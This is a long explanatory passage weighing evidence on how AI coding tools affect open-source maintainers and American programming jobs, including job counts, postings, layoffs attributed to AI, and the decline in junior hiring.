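
Afroz and colleagues also examined more than 2 million pull requests and issues from 294 widely used projects. They projected earlier trends into 2025 and compared the projection with what happened. The number of pull requests rose, and the share that projects accepted from one-time contributors was 18 per cent lower than projected, so a project expected to accept 50 out of 100 accepted about 41. The method can't separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed in 2025, but maintainers' accounts also suggest AI contributed. Some described invented screenshots, and people who reported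 a nonexistent fault and then submitted a "repair" that broke the program.

Some of these contributors want something to show employers, since a GitHub profile displays how often its owner contributes. Neil (2026), in *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, notes that people can now have an AI choose a project, find a fault and fix it without ever using the software themselves. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) cites researchers who describe such contributions as a tragedy of the commons, in which people exhaust a shared resource because each of them gains by using it. Here the resource is largely the maintainers' time. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports that a Linux Foundation survey found the problem is worst in the largest projects, whose maintainers' top concern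 is now burnout.

AI contributions may be improving, however. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a package for adding a text terminal to an app, and estimates that 80 per cent of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he writes that over the past year the fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. Users who once only complained about a fault can now send in a usable fix. SwiftTerm is much smaller than the worst-affected projects, though, and de Icaza knows the code well enough to spot a bad fix quickly.

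Other projects have become harder to join. GitHub now lets maintainers limit pull requests to people they have already approved. *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026) describes tighter rules at several projects, including the programming language Rust and the game engine Godot. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) argues that such limits reduce the number of contributions but do little for security, because some of the worst recent attacks came from accounts that projects already trusted.

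The limits also keep out newcomers who might have become maintainers. Afroz and colleagues consider this the greater long-term danger, because people usually join a project by submitting small fixes and take on more responsibility over several years. A project that stops accepting those fixes saves its maintainers time now but may have nobody to replace them when they leave.

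## Is the total number of programming jobs falling?

The number of American programming jobs was probably still rising in early 2026, but much more slowly than before 2022. Jobs with the title "computer programmer" are disappearing quickly, but there are few of them, and some of the work has moved to people with other titles. It is harder to say how much of the slowdown AI caused, because interest rates rose and the pandemic hiring boom ended in the same year that ChatGPT appeared.

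### Programmers and developers in the official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 109,870 computer programmers in its 2024 wage survey and 92,230 a year later, a fall of 16 per cent. The later figure comes from *Computer and Mathematical Occupations* on WageDex, a site that republishes the survey. The survey pools three years of responses, so its year-to-year changes are imprecise. Still, the occupation seems to have lost more than twice as many jobs in one year as the 7,200 the Bureau had expected it to lose in the decade to 2034.

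The number of software developers rose by 1.4 per cent, from 1,693,800 in 2024 (O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*) to 1,717,800 in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number to grow by a further 10 per cent by 2035, down from the 16 per cent ten-year growth it forecast a year earlier.

Relabelling could explain much of the contrast. If all 17,640 missing programmers had become "developers" while doing the same work, they would account for nearly three-quarters of the 24,000 new developer jobs. Relabelling on that scale is unlikely, since some programmers must have retired or lost their jobs. But relabelling would not affect the combined total for the two occupations, which grew by only about 6,000 jobs, or a third of one per cent.

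Some direct evidence suggests that the job titles "computer programmer" and "software developer" overlap. The Labor Department, as quoted in Vault's *Industry Outlook*, says that other workers, such as software developers, increasingly do some of the higher-skilled programming tasks. In Census surveys, people describe their duties in their own words and an analyst assigns the occupation. Crane and Soto reproduce some of these answers from 2018. One person classed as a software developer gave their duties as "computer programmer", while one classed as a computer programmer wrote "design and implement software".

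The number of jobs with the title "programmer" has also been shrinking for decades, since long before AI could write code, according to *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026).

### Job postings

Job postings have fallen much further than employment. Postings for software developers on the job site Indeed peaked in late February 2022 at more than double their early-2020 level (The FRED Blog's *Was there a tech-hiring bubble?*). By June 2026 they were about 27 per cent below their early-2020 level, while postings for all jobs were 1 per cent above theirs (Indeed Hiring Lab's *The Big Picture*). Software postings have therefore fallen by nearly two-thirds from their peak.

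Much of the fall in software job postings came too early for AI to have caused it. Fortune (2022) reported that postings dropped by nearly 30 per cent between December 2021 and October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) found that nearly half of the net decline in tech postings up to July 2025 happened before that release. From late 2023 to mid-2025, tech postings fell at about the same pace as postings for jobs with little exposure to AI, such as nursing and food service. AI may still have prevented a recovery.

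There has been some recovery since. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that software postings rose by almost 15 per cent between February 2025, when Claude Code appeared, and the summer of 2026, while postings overall fell by 7 per cent. Senior roles accounted for 71 per cent of the increase over the year to May 2026. The growth may already be over. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) used a database of openings at more than 9,000 technology companies and found in November that demand for engineers had stalled.

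Job postings measure how many people employers want to hire, not how many they employ. Employment in American computer and mathematical occupations was still 19 per cent above its 2019 level in 2024, despite the collapse in postings.

### Comparing coders with their colleagues

Crane and Soto tried to separate what happened to coders from what happened to the industries that employ them. If a software company shrinks because its customers are spending less, it will need fewer coders, accountants and salespeople. If only coding jobs decline, the cause is more likely to be specific to coding.

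They therefore calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if it had kept pace with the rest of each industry:

expected growth = sum over all industries of (share of coders who work in the industry × growth of its non-coder employment)

Suppose 60 per cent of coders work for software consultancies and 40 per cent for banks. If the consultancies' other staff grow by 3 per cent and the banks' by 1 per cent, expected coder growth is 2.2 per cent. If the number of coders grows by 1 per cent, the shortfall of 1.2 percentage points is specific to coders. Crane and Soto then tested whether the shortfall grew faster after November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The table shows their main estimates. Coder-intensive industries are those where coders make up more than a tenth of the workforce.

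| | Coder growth per year before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Slowdown relative to colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| All industries | 4.9% | 1.0% | 3.2 points a year |
| Coder-intensive industries | 6.1% | −0.1% | 3.6 points a year |
| Other industries | 3.9% | 1.9% | 3.0 points a year |

Coder employment was still growing, but about 3 points a year more slowly than the earlier pattern implied. Crane and Soto ran the same test on the fifth of jobs least exposed to AI and found no clear change in the main version, but a slowdown of about 1 point when they left out 2022 and 2023. They found no break in coders' average pay in 2022. But the average could hide a fall in pay if employers hired fewer juniors, leaving a more experienced workforce.

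By a rough calculation, three years of slower growth have left about 500,000 fewer coder jobs than there would otherwise have been. Crane and Soto don't claim that AI has removed 500,000 jobs from the economy. Many of the people who would have held those jobs will have found other work, and some may be using their coding skills in management or other occupations. The estimate also excludes jobs that AI creates by making the economy more productive.

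The method also takes the size of each industry as given. If AI makes software cheaper and software companies grow as a result, the predicted number of coders rises too, so the jobs added by that growth aren't counted as an effect of AI. Crane and Soto's historical check on bank tellers shows the problem. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work but also made branches cheaper to open. The method correctly shows that banks came to use fewer tellers relative to other staff, but it doesn't measure how many teller jobs the extra branches created. The 3-point estimate is therefore better evidence that employers shifted away from coders than of AI's overall effect on the number of coding jobs.

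The result depends on how Crane and Soto define a coder. When they made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, most estimates stayed negative, but about half lost statistical significance. The timing is also unclear. The gap between coders and their colleagues widened noticeably only in mid-2024, which would make sense if employers were waiting to see how good the tools became. But a formal test puts the break in June 2022, before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that this earlier break reflects the end of the pandemic rather than the arrival of AI.

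Payroll figures in the same paper suggest a smaller effect. Total employment in coder-intensive industries grew by 3.8 per cent a year before the pandemic and shrank by 1.0 per cent a year after ChatGPT's release. Since coders are a little over a quarter of that workforce and their growth slowed by about 6 percentage points, growth for everyone else must have slowed by roughly 4. The slowdown specific to coders would then be nearer 2 points a year than 3.6. This calculation mixes two surveys with slightly different industry definitions, but it suggests that the industries' own troubles explain more of the slowdown than the main estimates imply.

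### Interest rates, over-hiring and tax

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, just after software postings peaked. Software costs money long before it earns any, so companies have reason to build less of it when borrowing becomes expensive. Local figures also suggest that general economic conditions mattered. Between the period before the pandemic and early 2025, tech postings fell by 28 per cent in Austin, where other postings rose by 11 per cent, and by 51 per cent in Boston, where other postings fell by 8 per cent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab.

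Higher interest rates hit an industry that had just hired very quickly. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* argues that technology companies hired more in the pandemic boom than any other industry and then cut back harder. Crane and Soto's payroll figures fit this account: employment growth in coder-intensive industries sped up to 4.7 per cent a year between February 2020 and October 2022, but by 2025 average growth since 2020 was about in line with the earlier trend. Across the whole economy, however, the number of coders had only just returned to its pre-pandemic trend by late 2022. Over-hiring therefore explains the correction at technology companies better than it explains why coder employment weakened elsewhere.

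Comparing coders with their colleagues removes the effect of interest rates only if higher rates affect everyone in an industry equally, and they may not. A bank that cancels a new app needs fewer developers, but it still needs its accountants. Some of the apparent effect of AI could therefore come from companies cutting back on long-term projects.

The third rival explanation is a change in American tax law. Companies used to deduct developers' salaries from their income immediately, but from 2022 they had to spread the deduction over several years. Suppose a small company earned $1 million from its software and spent all of it on developers. It would have had no taxable profit under the old rule, but under the new one it could deduct only part of the salaries in the first year, so it owed tax on money it had already spent. Crane and Soto cite one study that found that research spending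 fell after the change, and another, covering more firms over a longer period, that found no fall in firms' internal research. They also found almost as large a slowdown outside the coder-intensive industries, where the tax change should have mattered less, so tax is unlikely to be the main cause.

Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom probably caused most of the collapse in postings in 2022 and early 2023, when AI tools were still weak. AI is a more plausible cause of the gap that opened from 2024, though a hiring freeze can take years to reduce headcount. Employers may also have stopped hiring before AI had made anyone more productive, because they expected it to replace coders.

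### Is demand for software elastic?

Bessen is more optimistic. He counts a record 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared. His total is well above the Bureau's 1.7 million, probably because he uses the household survey, in which people describe their own jobs.

His figures seem to conflict with those of Crane and Soto, whose broader group of coders gained only about 180,000 jobs over roughly the same period. If both are right, the other coding occupations, such as programmers and web developers, together lost more than 200,000 jobs. Some of that work may have disappeared, and some people may have had their job title changed to developer.

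Bessen measures productivity by dividing the inflation-adjusted value of American software output by the number of developers. Productivity grew by 3.9 per cent a year from 2003 to 2022 and by 6.0 per cent a year from 2022 to 2025. He estimates that output grew by about 9.3 per cent a year. Because output grew faster than productivity, he infers that demand is elastic and that higher productivity therefore creates jobs.

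Productivity here is output per developer, so saying that output grew faster than productivity is the same as saying that the number of developers grew. The comparison alone can't show why customers bought more. Lower prices are one possible reason, but demand can also grow at unchanged prices. The Bureau attributes its forecast of more developer jobs to the spread of AI, connected devices and other automation, and to worries about security. Application software prices were also rising in early 2026, which doesn't fit the lower-price explanation, at least for those months.

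The labour-demand formula given earlier shows that the effect of faster productivity growth on employment depends heavily on why employment is growing. Suppose output grows by 9.3 per cent a year, productivity grows by 6.0 per cent, and prices fall as fast as productivity rises. Employment then grows by about 3.3 per cent a year. The table shows three possible explanations for that growth, and what would happen to employment under each if productivity growth rose to 15 per cent while the other sources of demand stayed the same. The figures are approximate.

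| Elasticity of demand | Output growth from lower prices | Output growth from other causes | Job growth now | Job growth if productivity rises 15% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0% | 6.3% | +3.3% | −1.2% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 3.3% | +3.3% | +3.3% |
| 1.5 | 9.0% | 0.3% | +3.3% | +7.8% |

All three cases fit Bessen's figures equally well, but in the first case, better AI tools would reduce the number of jobs. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to compare kinds of software whose costs AI has cut by different amounts.

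Bessen's longer record is more persuasive. Output per developer rose by 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025 and employment still grew, so demand outpaced large productivity gains for two decades. Hiring by AI companies explains little of the recent growth, since Crane and Soto estimate that even on a generous count their staff make up less than 2 per cent of American coders. Bessen accepts that the pattern could end if customers no longer wanted much new software, or if producing it no longer required people. He considers neither likely soon, because people still have to design products and verify that they work.

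### What a finding of no effect can rule out

Most studies that compare occupations by their exposure to AI have found no clear fall in employment in the more exposed ones. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked how large a loss these studies could have missed, given their margins of error.

Between late 2024 and mid-2026, employed Americans spent 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours using generative AI. They reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their hours, or a little over a third of an hour for each hour of use. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, total employment would have fallen by only about 2 per cent, which is hard to detect among everything else that affects jobs.

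Meng and Chen then reran a comparison by the Budget Lab at Yale, using the same household survey as Crane and Soto. The result is consistent with full conversion of saved time into job cuts, which would give a response of 0.36 on their scale, because the data rule out only responses above 0.39. In an occupation that does a tenth of its work with AI, for example, full conversion would cut employment by about 3.5 per cent, and the data rule out only falls of more than about 3.8 per cent. A second comparison ruled out only responses above 0.45, where full conversion would give 0.35. A third, across 686 occupations, could not rule out full conversion either, and would need a margin of error less than half as large to do so.

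The null results do rule out a worse outcome, in which employers cut a full job for every job's worth of hours that people spent using AI. The response would then be 1, far above either limit. All these limits depend on strong assumptions, including that every occupation responds to AI in the same way.

That assumption is a particular problem when estimating the effect on programmers, because results for all exposed occupations mostly reflect other workers. Studies of programmers alone avoid this problem but have less data. For example, Chen and Stratton's estimate for firms that adopted agents doesn't rule out a 10 per cent cut in engineering jobs.

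### Layoffs blamed on AI

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month across all occupations, so only some of them were programmers. The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, but it includes layoffs that companies blamed on AI and would have made anyway. AI may therefore have eliminated more or fewer jobs than the count suggests.

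The monthly figures give another reason for doubt. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, the highest ever, but only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace people did not fall that sharply in five months, so the numbers probably depend heavily on a few large announcements and on which explanation companies prefer at the time.

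Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* that many claims of layoffs caused by AI are "AI washing", in which a company presents ordinary cost-cutting as a result of AI. When the payments company Block announced 4,000 layoffs in February 2026, its founder, Jack Dorsey, credited AI with making smaller teams possible. But Block had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Snap's chief executive also cited AI when the company cut about 1,000 jobs in April, after an activist investor had demanded savings. About 150 of those jobs were in Snap's augmented reality division and spanned many roles, whereas cuts caused by AI should have fallen on programmers throughout the company. In May, journalists linked 3,000 layoffs at the software company Intuit to AI, although its chief executive said AI had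 nothing to do with them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also cite New York's official notices of mass layoffs, which since March 2025 have included a box for cuts related to AI. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had ticked it, and it accounted for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. This evidence is useful because companies have less reason to try to impress investors on a government form. But they may leave the box blank for reasons such as avoiding bad publicity, so the true share is probably higher than two in a thousand.

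AI can lead to job losses even when it doesn't replace anyone's work. In Narayanan and Kapoor's survey evidence, which covers more than 1,000 executives worldwide, 21 per cent said they had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2 per cent had done so because of AI they had put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe a misleading story. But someone laid off because an executive overestimated AI still lost the job partly because of AI, even if the company later has to rehire. Spending on AI can also lead to job cuts. Andy Challenger, of the outplacement firm, said that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is" going to it.

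Narayanan and Kapoor are right that layoffs are a poor measure of what AI does to employment. Dismissing experienced staff is expensive and loses knowledge that a company needs to use AI well, so employers are more likely to hire fewer people than to lay people off. In October, Goldman economist Joseph Briggs also found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, the largest cuts may not come until the next recession.

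## Why are fewer young programmers being hired?

AI coding tools are probably one reason. When a scheduled contract review led large firms to adopt GitHub Copilot, they hired about 40 per cent fewer junior software engineers, though the margin of error is wide. They did not lay off noticeably more people. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom also cut hiring, and may have mattered more.

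### What payroll records show

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear continuously in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by the GPT-4 exposure scores described earlier and divides them into five groups.

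Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. For every 100 young people who had worked in the exposed jobs, there were now 89, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 there would have been if those jobs had kept pace with the others. In July 2025 the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 per cent.

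The shortfall comes from hiring. After 2022, the hiring rate for young people in the most exposed jobs fell behind the rate in the least exposed jobs. Their departure rate fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed ones.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues also looked at how people use AI in each occupation. The Anthropic Economic Index separates requests that hand Claude a whole task from requests in which a person works with it, for example by asking for an explanation or a check. Employment of the youngest workers grew about 10 percentage points more slowly for each standard deviation increase in whole-task use, but had no clear link with collaborative use. This is some of the study's better evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern.

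The 19 per cent figure, like other results for exposed occupations, mostly reflects people who aren't programmers, such as accountants, receptionists and customer service staff. Leaving out all computer occupations hardly changes the results, so a slump in technology hiring can't explain the whole pattern. The first version of the study, published in August 2025, reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20 per cent from its late-2022 peak. The researchers have since improved how they match job titles to exposure scores, so that number may have changed, but they still list software development among the occupations where employment of young people has fallen substantially.

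### How far to trust the payroll gap

The size of the gap depends on what the researchers allow for and which data they use. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth.

| Data and period | Allowing for | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| ADP, November 2022 to June 2026 | Nothing | −18 |
| | Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
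| | Remote work | −15 |
| | Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
| | All three | −8 (not significant) |
| ADP, 2022 to 2024 | Nothing | −13 |
| National survey, 2022 to 2024 | Nothing | −2 (not significant) |

Allowing for education makes the most difference to the estimate. Jobs that need a degree also tend to be exposed to AI, so it is hard to tell whether young people's employment is suffering because of AI or because of something else that affects graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But allowing for education could also hide part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range.

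The two groups of occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT. Exposed jobs did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the others by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the early gain, which was gone by late 2022. The other 17 left exposed jobs well below their 2018 and 2019 levels relative to the others, so a return to normal can't explain them.

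The national survey, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, is a more serious obstacle to applying the ADP figure to the whole economy. ADP's clients are larger than average, and young people they turned away may have found similar jobs elsewhere. However, most of the disagreement between ADP's records and the survey comes from education, health and public administration. Within professional services, information and finance, the gap is 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. Many programmers work in these industries, so the survey casts less doubt on the result for programmers.

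Another test compares jobs within the same firm, which controls for anything that affects all of a firm's young workers equally. Earlier versions of the study led with estimates of this kind, but these have proved fragile. When the researchers applied their 2025 sample rules to the new data, the estimated fall for the most exposed group shrank from about 11 to 5 per cent and lost statistical significance, while that for the second most exposed group rose from about 10 to 12 per cent and remained significant.

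A general slowdown in hiring could explain some of the pattern more simply. American firms have been hiring less and dismissing fewer people in all kinds of jobs, which mainly hurts people who don't yet have a job. A warehouse worker may have started at 18, while a graduate programmer is looking for a first job at 22, when employers are recruiting less. The slowdown could therefore hit young people in exposed jobs hardest even if AI had no effect. However, the researchers find a similar divergence among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, which weakens this explanation.

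In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen say they can't yet tell definitively whether AI is the cause. Their study describes what happened to young workers. To find out why it happened, researchers need to compare firms that differ only in whether they have AI.

### A natural experiment with contract reviews

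Firms that buy AI tools early differ from other firms. Among the 5,414 multinationals that Raymond and Dillon studied, those that eventually adopted GitHub Copilot had grown by 10.5 per cent in the year before September 2022, compared with 5.4 per cent for the rest. The adopters' hiring had surged in 2021 and then fallen back. A simple comparison with non-adopters after ChatGPT's release shows the adopters' technical hiring down by about a tenth but their technical workforce up by about 7 per cent. A researcher could cite the drop in hiring as evidence that AI destroys jobs, or the larger workforce as evidence that it creates them, but both differences partly reflect a boom that ended before the business version of Copilot existed.

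Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem by using the timing of large companies' software contract reviews. All the firms in their study already paid for GitHub's service for storing and reviewing code, which isn't an AI tool. A manager at such a firm can't install Copilot until lawyers, security staff and the purchasing department all approve it, and getting them together for one product is slow. But they already meet roughly once a year to review the GitHub contract, so adding Copilot is easier then.

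The firms' contracts had already set their review dates when Copilot for business went on sale in January 2023. One firm had its review in February and another in October, usually because of the month in which each had first signed up years earlier. This makes the reviews a natural experiment, in which something unrelated to the outcome determines who gets a treatment first. Until October, the second firm shows roughly what would have happened to the first without a review.

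The comparison would fail if firms also set their hiring budgets at these reviews. Raymond and Dillon checked for this and found that reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring. Later reviews had no effect on the hiring of accountants, which a general hiring freeze should have reduced. Larger firms tended to have earlier reviews, but allowing for size hardly changed the results.

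### From 7 per cent to 29 per cent

Twelve months after a review, firms were hiring 7.6 per cent fewer technical workers a month than firms still waiting for theirs. This understates the effect of adopting Copilot, because the review didn't change whether most firms used it. Some had already bought it and others still didn't want it. In the fourth quarter after a review, firms were only 21.5 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than those still waiting.

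If reviews affect hiring only through Copilot, the whole average fall must have happened at that fifth or so of firms, and must have been nearly five times as large there. Raymond and Dillon do this calculation in logarithms, with quarterly data. Hiring at all reviewed firms fell by 0.073 log points, or about 7 per cent, and

−0.073 ÷ 0.215 = −0.34 log points

which is a fall of 29 per cent. The same division with the monthly figures gives 34 per cent. The table shows the quarterly results for several groups of workers.

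| Change in hiring | All reviewed firms | Firms that adopted because of the review | 95% interval for those adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical workers | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +5% | +24% | −22% to +122% |

The intervals are very wide, and all of them include zero. The study is better evidence that Copilot reduced hiring than of the size of the reduction. Likewise, "no change" in the hiring of experienced engineers means only that the data are too imprecise to show a change.

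Raymond and Dillon compared kinds of work by having a language model read job descriptions written by technical workers and estimate how much of each job consisted of writing, testing, explaining and repairing code. The share ranged from 47 per cent for software engineers to 5 per cent for design engineers, who mostly work on hardware. Hiring fell among juniors in code-heavy roles, but it didn't fall more among juniors as a whole or in code-heavy roles as a whole. Compared with experienced hiring, junior hiring did about 20 per cent worse in code-heavy roles than in others, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. At firms that adopted Copilot, the estimates imply that the share of junior technical recruits who went into code-heavy roles fell from 72 to 52 per cent.

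The firms also became choosier about experienced software engineers. Those they hired had 1.3 more years of experience on average, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate rose by 4.7 percentage points. Hiring of experienced engineers from outside fell by about 13 per cent, but internal appointments did not fall.

Departures did not clearly rise, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12 per cent at reviewed firms. The technical workforce didn't shrink detectably either, as expected from the hiring figures. The average firm employed 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month, so a 7.6 per cent cut in hiring means 16 fewer recruits over a year, or 2 per cent of the workforce. Studies that measure total employment can therefore easily miss a fall in hiring that matters a great deal to new graduates.

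There is also no sign that the firms moved the work to India, where 58 per cent of them employed technical staff. If anything, hiring fell slightly more there than at home, but this estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive.

### How much of the slump does this explain?

Average technical hiring at these firms fell from 55 people a quarter in 2022 to 39 in 2024. Raymond and Dillon offer three estimates of Copilot's share in that decline. The share is 10 per cent if they count only the average effect of a review, 19 per cent if the full effect applies only to firms that adopted because of a review, and 51 per cent if every firm that adopted Copilot reacted just as strongly. The last assumption is a big one, because enthusiastic early buyers may have used the tool to take on more projects. Even on the highest estimate, about half of the decline had other causes.

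The study covers large, old companies, with about 8,300 employees on average. Some of the juniors they didn't hire may have found work at smaller firms, which might also expand because software development is cheaper. The data end in June 2025 and concern a coding assistant. Agents may have a larger effect, or may also affect more senior programmers. Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and the study relies on GitHub's sales records, though it isn't obvious which result Microsoft would have preferred.

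### Other studies and the case against AI

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2025) found a similar pattern in the résumés of about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms. It counted firms as adopters if they advertised for people to build generative AI into their work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. Slower hiring caused the fall, not more departures. The study covers far more of the economy than Raymond and Dillon's, but it is weaker evidence about causes, because firms that chose to advertise for AI specialists might have changed their mix of staff anyway.

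The strongest contrary evidence comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including software development. They ran the surveys at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024 and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving only about 3 per cent of their working time, which gave employers little scope to cut jobs.

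The Danish survey is a serious objection to the idea that AI had transformed office work by 2024. It is weaker evidence against the claim that firms hired fewer junior programmers, because it covered people who already had jobs. Raymond and Dillon also found no detectable effect on the total number of technical workers. The Danish workers were mostly using chatbots, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

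Lambert and Schindler (2026) blame remote work for the fall in junior hiring. *The Broken Ladder* finds that exposure to AI predicts little of the fall after accounting for how easily people can do a job from home. Juniors learn partly by sitting near experienced colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire them. But when Brynjolfsson and his colleagues repeated the analysis with ADP's records, AI exposure still predicted the fall and remote work did not. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, and nobody has established which data are more reliable on this point. Remote work is a less likely explanation for Raymond and Dillon's result, because it would have to have spread on the same schedule as GitHub's contract reviews.

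### Why juniors, if AI helps beginners most?

In experiments, beginners usually gain more from AI than experts do. But firms can give AI to senior programmers too, so these larger gains don't necessarily make juniors a cheaper substitute or mean that firms should hire more of them.

Suppose a hotel-booking company wants a routine feature. A junior programmer costs $400 a day and needs five days, plus half a day of a senior's time to explain the task and check the result. The senior costs $900 a day and could write the feature alone in three days. Delegating costs $2,450, compared with $2,700 for the senior working alone, so the company gives the work to the junior. Then both start to use AI. The junior now needs two days, a time saving of 60 per cent, and the senior needs a day and a quarter, a saving of 58 per cent. Although the junior saves a slightly larger share of time, delegating now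 costs $1,250 and the senior can do the work alone for $1,125. AI has shortened the coding but not the explaining and checking, so supervision is now a larger part of the cost of using a junior.

Whether it pays to delegate work to a junior depends on what else the senior could be doing. In this example, delegating used to pay whenever a day of the senior's time was worth more than $800 to the company, but AI raises that threshold to about $1,070. A company with plenty of valuable design work for its seniors would still want juniors, which is one reason cheaper software could eventually revive junior hiring.

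Junior programmers' work is also easier to automate because it is mostly routine programming, which a firm can hand to a machine without changing anything else. Senior programmers' coding is harder to separate from the rest of their job, which includes choosing a design, settling disagreements between teams and answering for the result. Raymond and Dillon suggest this as an explanation for their findings, and it is consistent with the fall in junior hiring being limited to code-heavy roles. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make a related distinction between textbook knowledge and knowledge that comes with practice. Young people's employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on textbook knowledge.

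Firms can also keep a junior job but change what it involves. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, examined 9.4 million American job advertisements from all industries, posted between January 2021 and June 2025. From the third quarter of 2023, the advertised work became less exposed to AI. About 52 per cent of this change came from employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, and 39 per cent from employers changing the tasks within similar jobs. The change in senior jobs came mainly from fewer advertisements for exposed jobs, while in junior jobs employers also changed the tasks. Some entry-level jobs may therefore keep the same title but involve less routine work.

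The expectations that led some executives to cut jobs may also have discouraged them from hiring juniors, who can take a year or two to become useful. If those expectations prove wrong, some of the hiring should return.

### Who will train the next seniors?

Experienced programmers were once juniors whom some firm paid while they learned. In the early 1960s, the economist Gary Becker explained why firms are reluctant to pay for training that is equally useful to other employers. Once the worker has the skill, a rival can hire them away with a higher salary, and the firm that paid for the training gets nothing back. Workers therefore usually pay for such training themselves, by accepting low wages while they learn.

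This arrangement relies on junior programmers doing routine work. A junior might, for example, produce $90,000 worth of routine code a year and take up $20,000 of senior colleagues' time, so the firm would break even on a salary of $70,000. After two years, the junior would be worth $130,000 a year to any employer. If an agent can produce the same routine code for $30,000, the junior's code is worth no more than that. After subtracting the $20,000 for supervision, the firm can afford a salary of only $10,000.

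The training is still worth having, because it would raise the programmer's output for decades. At the old salary, it would cost $60,000 a year for two years. The firm won't pay that, because a rival can hire the programmer in the third year, and few juniors can live on a $10,000 salary. Each firm does better by hiring seniors whom others have trained, but if every firm does this, none of them trains juniors.

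Garicano and Rayo (2025) analyse this problem in *Training in the Age of AI*, a theory of when apprenticeships remain viable. AI weakens apprenticeships by doing the work that beginners exchange for training. It can also strengthen them by making fully trained experts more valuable, which gives beginners more to gain. In the example, a trained programmer might become worth $200,000 instead of $130,000, which would give a junior with savings or a loan more reason to accept two years of low income.

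*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how automating entry-level work affects later generations of workers. In the model, beginners pick up practical knowledge by working alongside experts, so automating entry-level work raises output at once but leaves the next generation of experts knowing less. Ide roughly estimates that this would lower American economic growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year, depending on how much entry-level work disappears. AI that passes on expert knowledge can make up for part of this loss, but it may also give beginners less reason to learn by doing.

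Firms have some reasons to keep training programmers. A programmer who knows how one company's booking system works is worth more to that company than to a rival, so the company can recover some of the cost of training. Raymond and Dillon found that firms cut outside hiring of experienced engineers but not internal appointments, which suggests that firms still value such knowledge. But the same firms also cut junior hiring, and there is no sign yet that they are building up their own supply of future senior engineers.

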